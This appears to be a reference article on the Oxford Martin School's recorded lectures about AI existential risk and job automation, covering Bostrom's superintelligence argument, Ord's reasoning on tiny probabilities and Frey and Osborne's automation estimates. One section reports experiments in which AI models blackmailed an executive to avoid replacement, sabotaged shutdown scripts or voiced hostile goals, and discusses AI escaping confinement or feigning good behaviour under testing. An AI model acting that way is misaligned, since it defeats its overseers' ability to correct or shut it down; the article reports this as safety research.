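# Oxford Martin School lecture recordings on AI, employment and existential risk

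## The School, its recordings and their audience

The Oxford Martin School is a research school of the University of Oxford that supports work on large problems of this century, such as climate change, pandemics and the governance of new technology. It records many of its public lectures and seminars and puts them online for free. In some of these recordings, speakers discuss whether artificial intelligence poses an existential risk (a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential), how many jobs machines could take over, and how governments and companies should govern the technology. Several of these talks date from 2014, which is long enough ago to check their claims against what happened.

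### The School and its AI programmes

James Martin, a British author of books on computing and society, funded the School with gifts of more than £70 million, then the largest donation in the University of Oxford's history. It opened in 2005 as the James Martin 21st Century School. In 2009 Martin started a matched-funding challenge worth $50 million. According to *Oxford Martin School*, a page on the university's podcast site, 30 donors took part and the money created 19 new research programmes. The School took its present name in autumn 2010, after that expansion. Ian Goldin, its founding director, ran it from 2006 to 2016, and Charles Godfray became director in February 2018. Both often appear in the recordings, as speakers or in conversation with a guest.

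The AI talks come from several research groups, and a video's title rarely makes clear how these groups relate to the School. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which studied large-scale risks until it closed in 2024. The website of FHI's 2008 conference, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, places the institute in both the Faculty of Philosophy and the School. Bostrom was also founding director of the Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, which was part of the School, according to Foresight for Development's short profile, *Nick Bostrom*.

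Anders Sandberg and Carl Benedikt Frey, who spoke at the School in early 2014 on AI and automation respectively, were both fellows of that Programme. The School's talks on existential risk and its talks on jobs therefore partly share an origin, though they now look like separate literatures.

The School later had a separate programme on employment. The Oxford Martin School's *Saving labour* (2019), the notice for a February 2019 lecture, lists Frey as co-director of the Oxford Martin Programme on Technology and Employment. He was director of the School's Future of Work Programme by the time it last updated the video page for his 2014 seminar, the Oxford Martin School's *Replaced by robots?* (2014). The School's programmes also include the AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), which studies how governments, companies and international bodies should govern advanced AI, and a more recent one on detecting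 threats to AI systems.

### From the lecture theatre to the archive

A talk reaches the public first as a live webcast. The School printed a YouTube address in its event notices for Bostrom's book talk in October 2014, which it hosted with FHI and the Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, and for Frey's seminar with the machine-learning researcher Maike Osborne on 13 March 2014. The seminar notice, the Oxford Martin School's *Replaced by robots?* (2014), gives 4.30pm as the start of the seminar and 3.30pm as the start of the webcast, so one of the times is presumably an error. Later the School also streamed events through Crowdcast, a live-event platform.

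Afterwards the School posts the video on a page of its website, with a date and sometimes a line of description. The recording of Frey's 2019 lecture is on the original event page instead. These pages are for watching the videos, while the podcast portal, the university's site for free audio and video recordings, is the place to look for a downloadable file, a transcript or a licence to copy.

Even there, entries vary from talk to talk. The entry for Frey's book talk, the Oxford Martin School's *The technology trap* (2019), has video, audio, a transcript and a Creative Commons licence, which lets others copy and adapt the recording if they credit it, make no commercial use of it and share their own version on the same terms. The Oxford Martin School's *Data work*, a 47-minute talk by Gina Neff of the Oxford Internet Institute, has video, audio and a transcript but no such licence. Bostrom's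 talk, the Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2015), has audio and the licence but no video or transcript. Anyone who wants to quote Bostrom from the portal must transcribe the words from nearly 72 minutes of audio, and anyone who wants to watch the talk must go to the School's site or YouTube.

Some recordings never made it to the portal. The seminar series "Blurring the lines: the changing dynamics between man and machine" ran from late January to mid-March 2014. The School's own playlist, *Blurring the lines*, has seven videos, which cover, in order, citizen science, smartphones in medicine, AI (Sandberg), the mapping of biodiversity, drone strikes, indoor sensors, and automation and the workforce (Frey and Osborne). The portal's series of the same name has only the first three seminars, all dated 24 February 2015. This looks more like an unfinished batch upload than a decision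 about which talks to keep, though this is a guess.

The portal does not include the 2014 seminar by Frey and Osborne. The seminar presented their estimate that nearly half of US jobs could be susceptible to computerisation, their word for the automation of a job by computer-controlled equipment. Frey's speaker page on the portal, the University of Oxford's *Carl Benedikt Frey*, lists the 2019 book talk and a January 2020 seminar from a different series, Ethics in AI. A reader who took that list as complete would wrongly conclude that nobody had recorded the 2014 seminar or the *Saving labour* lecture of February 2019. The School has a video page for the seminar, and the Future of Humanity Institute posted a news item at the time with a link to the video. The School's playlist credits the seminar to Frey alone, so a search for Osborne's name would miss it.

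### What the portal holds

The School's main series on the portal, *Public Lectures and Seminars*, goes back to April 2008 and had 152 episodes in a copy dated 12 November 2026. A test copy of the portal numbers the series up to 156 because it includes four talks from 2008 and 2009 that are absent from the live site. These talks, by Jeffrey Sachs, James Martin, David Sandalow and Paul Collier, are not about AI. Apple Podcasts listed 116 episodes of the series in June 2024.

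The newest episode, on British development policy, is dated 30 May 2024, and no others had been added by November 2026. The School's most recent items elsewhere on the portal are interviews about international institutions, from November 2024. The School has continued recording, however. Around September 2025 it used its YouTube channel to advertise a full talk by Richard Susskind on six possible futures for AI, which is newer than anything in its portal series. Someone who follows the School only through a podcast app would reasonably think that its lectures had ended.

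The main series also has an earlier gap. Between 18 August 2015 and 13 May 2019 it gained only two episodes, one on refugees and one on climate change, so it includes nothing the School's speakers may have said about AI in those years.

Six of the 152 episodes, about 4 percent, are about AI if we count those whose title or short description in the series list mentions artificial intelligence, superintelligence (an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest) or the automation of work. A different rule could give a different count. Five of the six are among the newest hundred episodes, and the sixth, Bostrom's, is in the second part of the Oxford Martin School's *Public Lectures and Seminars*.

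| Speaker and subject | Date added | Captions | Creative Commons licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, superintelligence | 17 February 2015 | No | Yes |
| Garry Kasparov, human performance and AI | 18 August 2015 | No | Yes |
| Carl Benedikt Frey, automation in history | 4 December 2019 | Yes | Yes |
| Daniel Susskind, a world without work | 3 February 2020 | Yes | No |
| Gina Neff, the human work behind AI systems | 16 February 2021 | Yes | No |
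| Yvonne Jones and Phil Biggin, AlphaFold and protein structure | 18 February 2021 | Yes | No |

A looser rule would also include a 2013 discussion of autonomous and remote-controlled weapons, making seven recordings. The strict rule probably misses some relevant material. Martin Rees's 2021 conversation about the prospects for humanity may well touch on AI, but neither its title nor its description mentions it. Even so, AI is a minor theme of the series. Three titles contain "AI" or "artificial intelligence", compared with 16 that contain "climate" and 11 that contain "Covid". None of the six recordings is mainly about how governments should regulate AI, and all six went online before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

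Across the whole series, captions begin in May 2019, and nearly every recording after that has them. On the test copy, no recording after 6 December 2019 has a Creative Commons mark. As the last two columns of the table show, Frey's is the only one of the six talks with both captions and an open licence. The older AI talks are openly licensed but have no captions, and the newer ones have only captions.

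The portal dates in the table show when recordings were added to the site, which can be more than a year after the event. The School's video page for Bostrom's talk, *Superintelligence* (2014), is dated 14 October 2014, four months before the portal's date. The School's event notice for Sandberg's seminar, *Artificial intelligence* (2014), gives the date as 13 February 2014, while the portal gives 24 February 2015. FHI held its conference on global catastrophic risks in July 2008, but Bostrom's introduction to it is dated 17 August 2009 in the University of Oxford's full list of School episodes, *Oxford Martin School*.

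Eleven episodes of the main series are also dated 17 February 2015, and 13 are dated 18 August 2015, too many for these all to be lecture dates. The event notice is a better source for when a speaker made a prediction. The School's video pages come close but can be off by a day. The Frey and Osborne seminar, for example, took place on 13 March 2014, but its video page is dated the 14th. An error of a few months matters little for most lectures, but it matters more for forecasts about a field that moves as fast as AI, because it can make a speaker seem late to recognise a development they had predicted.

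### How many people watch and listen

YouTube is the School's largest outlet by number of recordings. On 28 March 2026 the channel had 40,700 subscribers, 902 videos and 6.4 million views, according to banner.yt's *Oxford Martin School*, a third-party page that copies channel statistics. The portal had 271 School episodes that month.

Those totals work out at about 7,100 views per video. A typical lecture may have had far fewer, since a few widely shared videos can raise the average well above what most of them get. No dated view count has turned up for Bostrom's talk, the Frey and Osborne seminar, or any other individual AI talk on the channel, so it is unclear whether the School's AI talks draw more or fewer viewers than its talks on climate or development.

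The Oxford Martin School's podcasts have few ratings on Apple Podcasts. Its *Public Lectures and Seminars* had an average of 4.2 out of 5 from five ratings on 7 March 2026. *About Oxford Martin School*, a page on the podcast-tracking site Pod Engine, listed an average of 3.0 from two ratings in Apple's US store on 22 June 2026. The two averages may belong to different feeds, because the portal supplies Apple with separate audio and video versions. Apple shows no ratings for the School's *Blurring the lines*. The ratings come from at most seven people, too few to show what listeners think of the series. They also don't indicate how many people listen, because most listeners never rate a podcast. Download figures would be far more useful, but the portal does not display them.

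Reactions to the channel's written posts provide the only comparison between AI and the School's other subjects. In a copy dated 4 January 2026, ten posts had between zero and seven reactions each. The post about Richard Susskind's talk had three, and the launch of the AI threat detection programme had two. A post on mandatory net-zero rules had seven, and two on plastics had none. A handful of colleagues could account for differences this small. Reactions also measure interest in the posts rather than the lectures, which people can watch without seeing the posts that advertise them.

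Even better view counts would not show how much of a lecture people watched, or how many people watched it. A view counts the same whether the viewer stays for the whole hour or leaves after the introductions. YouTube gives channel owners figures on watch time, but the public page has only the total number of views. One person who returns to a talk five times can add several views, and a lecturer who plays it to a class of 200 adds only one.

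Use in teaching is especially hard to measure. A Creative Commons licence allows a university to copy Bostrom's audio to its own course site, where neither YouTube nor the portal can record who listens. View counts also exclude journalists and civil servants who read the transcript of Frey's book talk, and people who read about a speaker's argument in a newspaper article based on the talk. A low count would therefore be weak evidence that a lecture had no influence. View counts also do not show whether a lecture changed anybody's mind.

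## Talks on existential risk and superintelligence

The School's recordings on existential risk begin with the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference, which FHI held at Oxford's Saïd Business School from 17 to 20 July 2008. FHI invited experts on asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and many other subjects, and AI was a small part of the programme. The event page, the Oxford Martin School's *Conference* (2008), lists many topics but not AI.

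### The 2008 conference and its survey

The portal has six of the programme's 21 lectures, plus Bostrom's introduction. The University of Oxford's series page, *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference 2008*, lists the six as Toby Ord on how far to trust very small risk estimates, Robin Hanson on social collapse, James Hughes on millennialist thinking, Michelangelo Mangano on particle physics, Fred Adams on the far future of the universe and Ali Nouri on biotechnology. None of these lectures is mainly about AI.

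Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had two slots, one on thinking rationally about the end of the world and the other for the talk on AI. The portal has neither talk. Yudkowsky suggested in the abstract for the AI talk (*Global Catastrophic Risks Conference*) that people overlook intelligence as a force in humanity's future because it is hard to analyse.

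The journalist Ronald Bailey described the talk in Reason's *The End of Humanity*, which confirms that it took place. FHI paid Bailey's travel costs but set no conditions on the reporting. In Bailey's account, Yudkowsky showed human minds as a small dot in a vast space of possible minds. He said that a machine running a million times faster than a brain could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and that it could rewrite its own code to become more intelligent. He also said that humanity would have only one chance to build a friendly one. Much of this reappears in Bostrom's later book, so the missing recording is probably the one a student of the School's AI talks would most want to hear.

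In the summary of his lecture in the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008), Hanson observed that small disasters are common and huge ones rare. For wars and earthquakes, he expected most of the harm to come from the rare extremes that kill most people on Earth. He therefore considered refuges from which a few survivors could rebuild. Yudkowsky, by contrast, thought there would be nowhere to hide from an unfriendly AI, which would make refuges useless against it.

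FHI also gave the participants an informal survey asking for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) reported the median answers in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, some of which appear below.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
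| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| All causes together | not asked | not asked | 19% |

Nanotechnology weapons and AI have the highest median estimate for extinction. For AI, the median is the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, while for nuclear war it falls from 10 percent for a billion deaths to 1 percent for extinction. The respondents seem to have thought that an AI disaster would either be fairly small or kill everyone.

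These numbers are weak estimates of the risk itself. The respondents were attending a four-day conference on catastrophe, so they were not a neutral sample, and the report does not give the number who answered. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the true medians could be lower. They told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". The survey is more useful as a record of what these attendees believed in 2008, six years before *Superintelligence* was published.

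### Ord on very small probabilities

The survey answers were guesses, whereas physicists at the conference had to defend calculated risk estimates that were almost zero. Critics feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator that the CERN laboratory near Geneva was about to start, could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth.

The recording of Ord's talk *Probing the Improbable* (2009) runs for 39 minutes and covers the philosophy of such risks and the collider. The programme listed Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg as co-presenters. The account below comes from the paper of the same name (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), which sets out the argument in full.

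Suppose a safety report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. That number is correct only if the report's reasoning is correct. Let X be "the catastrophe happens" and A be "the safety argument is sound". Then:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The report gives only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. For the other values, Ord and his co-authors suppose a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The first term is then just under one in a billion, and the second is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so the total would hardly change even if the physicists reduced the first term to zero by improving their calculation.

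One flawed argument in a thousand may be too low a guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that top journals get. Serious flaws must be more common than retractions, because some go unnoticed. A flaw can lie in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was far too low because nobody yet knew about radioactivity. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left a reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's used metric.

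Safety assessments of particle colliders have a history of errors. One analysis for an earlier American collider put the risk of a particular disaster below two in a billion per year, using a calculation with about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent. That collider had been running for five years when Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark found a gap in its safety case. They pointed out that our survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. Another team had described a risk of up to one in 5,000 as "a comfortable margin of error" and revised its paper after a critic objected, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009).

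*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) traces how the safety arguments for the LHC also kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but in 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might. CERN replied in a 2003 report that any black hole would evaporate at once, and a year later a leading physicist cast doubt on the theory behind that reply. CERN then commissioned the work that led to a 2008 paper by Mangano and Steven Giddings. Johnson cites Mangano's lecture, which is in the same series as Ord's, for disaster probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. On Ord's reasoning, a number that small is almost irrelevant because the chance that somebody made a mistake is much larger.

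The case made by Ord and his co-authors is weakest on P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails. This chance could be very low, since a bad argument for safety doesn't make a thing dangerous. If we set it at one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the second term shrinks to one in a trillion and the report's original figure stands. Ord and his co-authors admit that we have very little idea what the right value is, but reply that a low one has to be justified. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and one safety argument in 10,000 is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 percent. They also agree that independent arguments help, and praise Mangano and Giddings for offering several, each of which applies if the one before it fails.

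Ord's formula gives a good reason to distrust tiny probabilities, though it can't tell us what to put in their place. It is less useful for AI than for colliders, because if the starting estimate is 10 percent, allowing for a flawed argument might move it only to 10.001 percent. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a related point against those who see AI risk as "Pascal's mugging", a case where a huge imagined loss outweighs a minuscule probability. It argues that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from minuscule. The formula would matter in judging an AI developer's claim that a system is almost certainly safe.

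### Hughes on millennialist thinking

The bioethicist Hughes (2008) raised a different doubt about the people who worry. In his 31-minute lecture, *Avoiding Millennialist Cognitive Biases*, he applied the idea of millennialism to hopes and fears about technology. Millennialism is the belief that the present world will soon end and give way to a transformed one. In his abstract, he names the errors as over-optimism, over-pessimism, fatalism and messianism, the belief that a chosen person or group will save everyone.

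Several parts of Yudkowsky's talk seem to match items on this list. In Bailey's account, Yudkowsky held that the creation of AI was essentially inevitable, which sounds like fatalism. His main recommendation was more mathematical research on friendly AI, which his own institute did, and Bailey called this recommendation "somewhat self-serving". Hughes himself wondered aloud how long it would be before people started shooting AI researchers to prevent a *Terminator* future.

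But a forecast can sound like prophecy and still be right. Fears of nuclear war also had an apocalyptic tone, and the weapons were real. Biases can also make people underestimate risks. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, a chapter in the conference's companion book, Yudkowsky (2008) described people who refuse even heavily subsidised flood insurance, perhaps because they cannot picture a flood worse than those they have seen. Nobody has seen human extinction, so this evidence suggests that most people might worry too little about it.

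Later research supports part of Hughes's case. According to *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, the University of British Columbia's summary of its own study, people who thought divine forces control the end of the world were less likely to support preventive measures. This fits his warning about fatalism, but it applies less well to the AI researchers at the conference, because they thought humans would cause the disaster and could prevent it.

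Hughes probably wouldn't object to that. *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (Cannon, 2008) reproduces his abstract for a related essay, in which he proposed to use millennialism's energy while avoiding its distortions. His list works best as a check on one's own reasoning. It can't settle whether superintelligence is dangerous, because that depends on how such systems would behave.

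### Sandberg and Bostrom in 2014

Sandberg, who had worked on both the survey and the Ord paper, gave the AI seminar in the Oxford Martin School's "Blurring the lines" series in February 2014. The 57-minute recording is on the portal as video and audio. The School announced beforehand that the seminar would cover how close we are to genuine AI, whether it will look as we expect, and how to handle the risks. Other announced topics were self-replicating machines and mind uploading (copying a brain into a computer in enough detail for the copy to think).

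The question about appearance is still relevant. Sandberg trained in computational neuroscience and wrote a doctorate on neural network models of memory, so it was natural for him to look to brains. The systems that have since come closest to general ability are also neural networks, but they learned mostly from huge quantities of human text and were built without scanning a brain.

Bostrom spoke on 13 October 2014 at 17:00, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Oxford Martin Lecture on Superintelligence* (2014). The portal's description of the 72-minute audio gives little detail beyond the fact that Bostrom is discussing his book, but the Oxford Martin School summarised the book more fully in its event notice. According to that summary, humans dominate other animals because of their brains, so the fate of gorillas now depends more on us than on them. Our own fate could come to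 depend on a superintelligence in the same way. Our one advantage is that we make the first move, and the School asks whether we could arrange a "controlled detonation".

The four steps below come from the book, *Superintelligence* (2014), and not from the recording.

Goals are independent of intelligence, an idea Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to reach a goal, and almost any level of it could in principle go with almost any goal. For example, a superintelligence could devote itself to making paperclips even if it understood that humans find this absurd.

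**Different goals lead to similar intermediate aims.** A system whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to prove theorems are both more likely to succeed if they keep running, keep their present goals, and gain more computing power and resources. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. It means a machine could be dangerous to humans without hating them, for example if they are in its way or plan to switch it off.

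**The change could be fast.** Bostrom expresses the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve further.

In an invented example, researchers supply 100 units of effort a year and each point of capability takes 10 units, so the system gains 10 points a year. If the system becomes good enough at AI research to add 900 units of its own, and each point still takes 10 units, it gains 100 points a year, and its contribution grows as it improves. But if the easy discoveries have run out and each point now takes 100 units, the system again gains 10 points a year, despite ten times the effort. An intelligence explosion therefore requires research effort to grow faster than the difficulty of further gains.

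The speakers of 2008 already disagreed about how quickly AI would take off. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated it online later that year, and Hanson doubted that a single system could race ahead of the rest of the world. Bostrom thought a fast or moderately fast takeoff was more likely than a slow one. He also rejected the usual picture of a wide gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein in a TED talk, which CSER, a Cambridge centre for research on existential risk, quoted when the talk went online. If the gap is small for a machine, AI could cross it quickly.

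If a system may become more capable than its makers, they need to solve the control problem before it does. They could limit what the system can do, for example by isolating it, or they could shape its goals. But a clever system might find a way out of its isolation, and goals are easy to specify wrongly. For example, a machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces. Testing may not help much either, because a system with bad goals has reason to behave well until it is strong enough to act on them. Michael Cohen's later proposal on agents that nobody can safely test starts from a similar difficulty.

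### Does the argument hold up?

The first step shows only that a capable system could have terrible goals. The best objection is that it doesn't show that the methods people actually use tend to produce such a system. Today's language models learn from human writing, and further training rewards them for being helpful, so engineers aren't picking goals at random from the space of possible minds. These models are also good at working out what a vague request means, so the example of a machine that takes "make people smile" literally now seems a poor guide to what will go wrong.

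Bostrom's side replies that knowing what people want is different from wanting it, and that training rewards behaviour that looks good to the trainers. In an interview with the writer Martin Ford, Bostrom described the danger as a system that very competently pursues an objective different from what we really want. A better understanding of humans would not remove that danger and could make such a system more persuasive.

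Experiments can test some of this. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a capable OpenAI model on a narrow set of examples of writing insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave hostile answers to some unrelated questions, including that AI should enslave humans. This supports the first step, since a little further training changed the model's behavior across many subjects, while most of its ability came from its original training.

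The evidence on shared intermediate aims is more mixed. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic put 16 models in charge of email at fictional companies and gave them harmless business goals. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Models from several developers often resorted to blackmail. This is close to what Bostrom predicted, though the researchers had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options.

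In another 2025 experiment, Palisade Research found that some OpenAI models sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down mid-task. Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the test with instructions making clear that shutdown took priority, and the resistance disappeared. At least in that test, the models seem to have been confused about which instruction mattered most, which would explain the result without a drive to survive.

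AI systems now help to improve AI. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had found a faster way to do a calculation used in training the company's Gemini models, which cut their training time by about 1 percent. AI's share of such research has grown since. Bostrom's equation includes this feedback, but its existence doesn't show whether the difficulty of improving AI is growing just as fast. Progress so far has been quick and fairly continuous over years, far slower than the takeoff within days that he considered possible. A takeoff over months or years is harder to rule out.

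On balance, the first two steps look stronger than they did in 2014, when only reasoning supported them. The third remains open. Researchers still build on the framework. For example, in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) draw on Bostrom and on I. J. Good, the mathematician who described an intelligence explosion in the 1960s.

### Susskind's six futures

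Richard Susskind, a writer on law and technology who has worked on AI since the early 1980s, discussed his book *How to Think About AI* with Ian Goldin at the School on 16 June 2025. The event page, the Oxford Martin School's *Book talk* (2025), has the recording. In a later YouTube post, the Oxford Martin School listed the six directions for AI that Susskind outlines in it:

1. The hype hypothesis: AI reaches its limits and interest fades.
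2. Generative AI+: today's tools get better but remain narrow.
3. Artificial general intelligence (AGI): machines match human intelligence.
4. Superintelligence: machines surpass it.
5. The singularity: humans and machines merge.
6. AI evolution: intelligent systems replace us.

The list of six futures comes from the School's post. The book may divide them differently, since getAbstract's commercial summary, *How to Think About AI*, lists five. The six also overlap, since the third could be a stage on the way to the fourth, which could lead to either of the last two. Progress since the talk has made the first look the least likely.

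In an interview published two weeks after the talk, Marr's *AI Could Reshape Humanity And We Have No Plan For It* (2025), Susskind advised planning for AGI between 2030 and 2035, though he was not certain that it would arrive by then. Part of his case for rapid change was that the computing power available for training doubles every six months, which he said would mean a billion-fold increase over ten years. At that rate, ten years would give about a million-fold increase, and a billion-fold increase would take fifteen. This is an example of the calculation mistakes that Ord warned about, though it doesn't refute Susskind's forecast.

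Bostrom's book is mainly about how we could survive what corresponds to Susskind's fourth future. Susskind considers several futures and a wider range of harms, which in his interview with Marr included mass unemployment, the concentration of power in a few companies and the risk of failing to use AI where it could help. That last risk matters for policy because a delay that looks purely cautious in Bostrom's framework also means losing benefits in Susskind's.

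Bostrom and Susskind also treat human replacement differently. Bostrom saw a machine takeover that destroyed humanity's potential as the catastrophe to prevent. Susskind offered for consideration a hypothesis he credited to cosmologists such as Martin Rees, that humanity's only contribution to the cosmos may be to create a greater intelligence that spreads through the universe and replaces us. Whether that would be a disaster depends partly on what the successors are like, which can't be determined from a list of possible futures.

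## Talks on automation and jobs

The School's talks on employment are about which jobs machines can do and what happens to the people who hold them. They begin with Frey and Osborne's 2014 seminar, "Replaced by robots?", and its estimate that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of automation. The School announced that the seminar would also cover whether low-skilled workers would need to retrain to stay in work. The account of the estimate below is based on the paper behind the seminar, not the recording.

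### How Frey and Osborne got 47 percent

Economists had mostly assumed that computers could automate only routine tasks, those a programmer can write rules for. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) argued that machine learning had removed this limit, because systems could now learn from data how to do tasks nobody could write rules for. They thought that, given enough data, machines could do almost any task that didn't involve one of three bottlenecks: perceiving and handling irregular objects, creative intelligence, and social intelligence.

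To turn this into numbers, they and a group of machine-learning researchers first read the descriptions of 70 occupations in O*NET, a US Labor Department database. They gave an occupation a 1 if state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, assuming the necessary data existed, and a 0 otherwise. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about.

They then described each occupation by nine O*NET ratings, chosen to represent the bottlenecks. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces stand for perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts stand for creativity. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others stand for social intelligence.

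A Gaussian process classifier, a statistical model that gives similar scores to occupations with similar ratings, learned from the 70 labels and then scored all 702 occupations in the dataset. Roughly speaking, it estimates a hidden value f for each occupation and converts it into a probability:

P(computerisable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An f of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, an f of 3 gives about 0.95, and an f of −3 gives about 0.05. An occupation unlike any of the 70 gets a probability near 0.5, because the 70 provide little information about it.

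| Occupation | Hand label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | none | 0.99 |
| Waiters and waitresses | 0 | 0.94 |
| Carpenters | none | 0.72 |
| Janitors and cleaners | none | 0.66 |
| Software developers (applications) | none | 0.042 |
| Recreational therapists | none | 0.0028 |

Telemarketers have the highest score and recreational therapists the lowest. Both talk to people all day, but a telemarketer can largely follow a script, while a therapist has to notice and respond to how a patient feels.

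The last step was to add up the workers by their occupation's score. Occupations scoring 0.7 or more employed 47 percent of the US workforce in 2010, those scoring below 0.3 employed 33 percent, and those in between employed the rest. All workers in an occupation were counted together, so the 47 percent includes every carpenter and no janitors, although the two occupations have similar scores.

Frey and Osborne checked the model by training it on half of the labels and testing it on the other half, and they repeated this 100 times. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled non-automatable, the model rated the first as more automatable about 89 percent of the time. This shows that the model could reproduce the experts' opinions, but not that those opinions were right.

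Experts labelled waiters 0, meaning not automatable, but Frey and Osborne's model gave the job a 0.94 probability of automation. Frey and Osborne later cited Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, as proof that the model was right. Eatsa closed its restaurants in 2019, and most other restaurants still employ waiters.

Frey and Osborne did not present the 47 percent as a forecast of job losses, and wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, any of which could delay automation for decades. They also did not count new jobs. Osborne and Frey looked back at the study in *Automation and the future of work* (2018) and said it "wasn't even a prediction".

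Readers had some reason to take the estimate as a forecast. "The Future of Employment" describes its probability scale as "a rough timeline" and says that the high-risk jobs could be automated "perhaps over the next decade or two". The School's notice for the seminar gave the period as "over the next two decades". Frey also defended the estimate to the New Statesman as "the most methodologically solid prediction out there".

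### Why another team got 9 percent

Other researchers soon applied the scores to other countries and got figures as high as 59 percent, for Germany. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) challenged the underlying assumption that everyone in an occupation does the same work. They used an international survey in which workers report their own tasks. They assigned Frey and Osborne's scores to the American respondents, estimated how the scores varied with people's tasks and other characteristics, and used the result to predict a score for each worker.

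With the same cut-off of 0.7, they found that 9 percent of US jobs were at high risk, which was also the average across 21 OECD countries. The share ranged from 6 percent in Korea to 12 percent in Austria.

Two studies that start from the same scores can differ by a factor of five if one scores a whole occupation, the other scores workers individually, and both count only those above a cut-off. Suppose there are 100 bookkeepers. Frey and Osborne give bookkeepers a score of 0.98, so all 100 count as high-risk. If we instead score them one by one and get values spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.8, only about 25 pass the cut-off of 0.7. The average risk falls by less than half, but the number counted as high-risk falls by three quarters.

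Arntz and her co-authors had evidence that such a spread exists. Only 24 percent of American bookkeepers and 4 percent of retail salespeople had jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. But contact with people doesn't prove that a job needs a person. Frey and Osborne had already pointed out that cashiers meet customers face to face, yet self-service technology had replaced much of their work.

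Part of the gap is probably statistical. A regression's predictions cluster more closely around the average than the scores used to fit it, so fewer of them would pass 0.7 even if all bookkeepers did identical work. The survey also recorded only broad occupational groups, so the researchers had to match each American to several possible scores, which made extreme predictions even less likely.

In their 2018 reply, Osborne and Frey objected that the 9 percent study used workers' sex, education and income as inputs. That approach implausibly rates a female taxi driver with a PhD as safer from self-driving cars than a man who has driven a taxi for decades. An OECD study of 32 countries, summarised in IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018), was harder for them to answer because it left out such characteristics and still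 put only 14 percent of jobs at high risk. Osborne and Frey replied that its linear model was less accurate on the expert labels, and that truck drivers' tasks surely don't vary enough to explain the difference. They also expected firms to simplify varied work so that machines could do it, as farms did when they adopted the tractor.

The objection about sex and income is good, but the claim that tasks hardly vary within an occupation is weaker, because they offered no measurements of their own. They also noted that the median job in the OECD study had a 48 percent probability of automation, so the studies differ less about a typical job than the headlines suggest. Neither 47 nor 9 percent is a good basis for policy, because the results are so sensitive to the cut-off.

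*Behind the headline number*, a critical review, found major problems in the method, especially in the hand labels. It also compared the scores with changes in US employment between 2013 and 2018, and found that the scores explained no more than older measures of how routine a job is. This was a useful test, though five years is a short period for testing a claim about a decade or two.

### From machines to their enemies

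By 2019 Frey had turned from what machines can do to how people react to them. The Oxford Martin School announced "Saving labour: automation and its enemies" (28 February) as a talk on the social consequences of automation and the lessons from earlier periods when machines replaced workers. Frey's talk on *The Technology Trap* later that year had the same theme. The account below is based on the transcript of that later talk. Quotations should be checked against the audio, because the captions contain errors such as "Engels prowess" for "Engels' pause" and "Melbourne" for Malmö.

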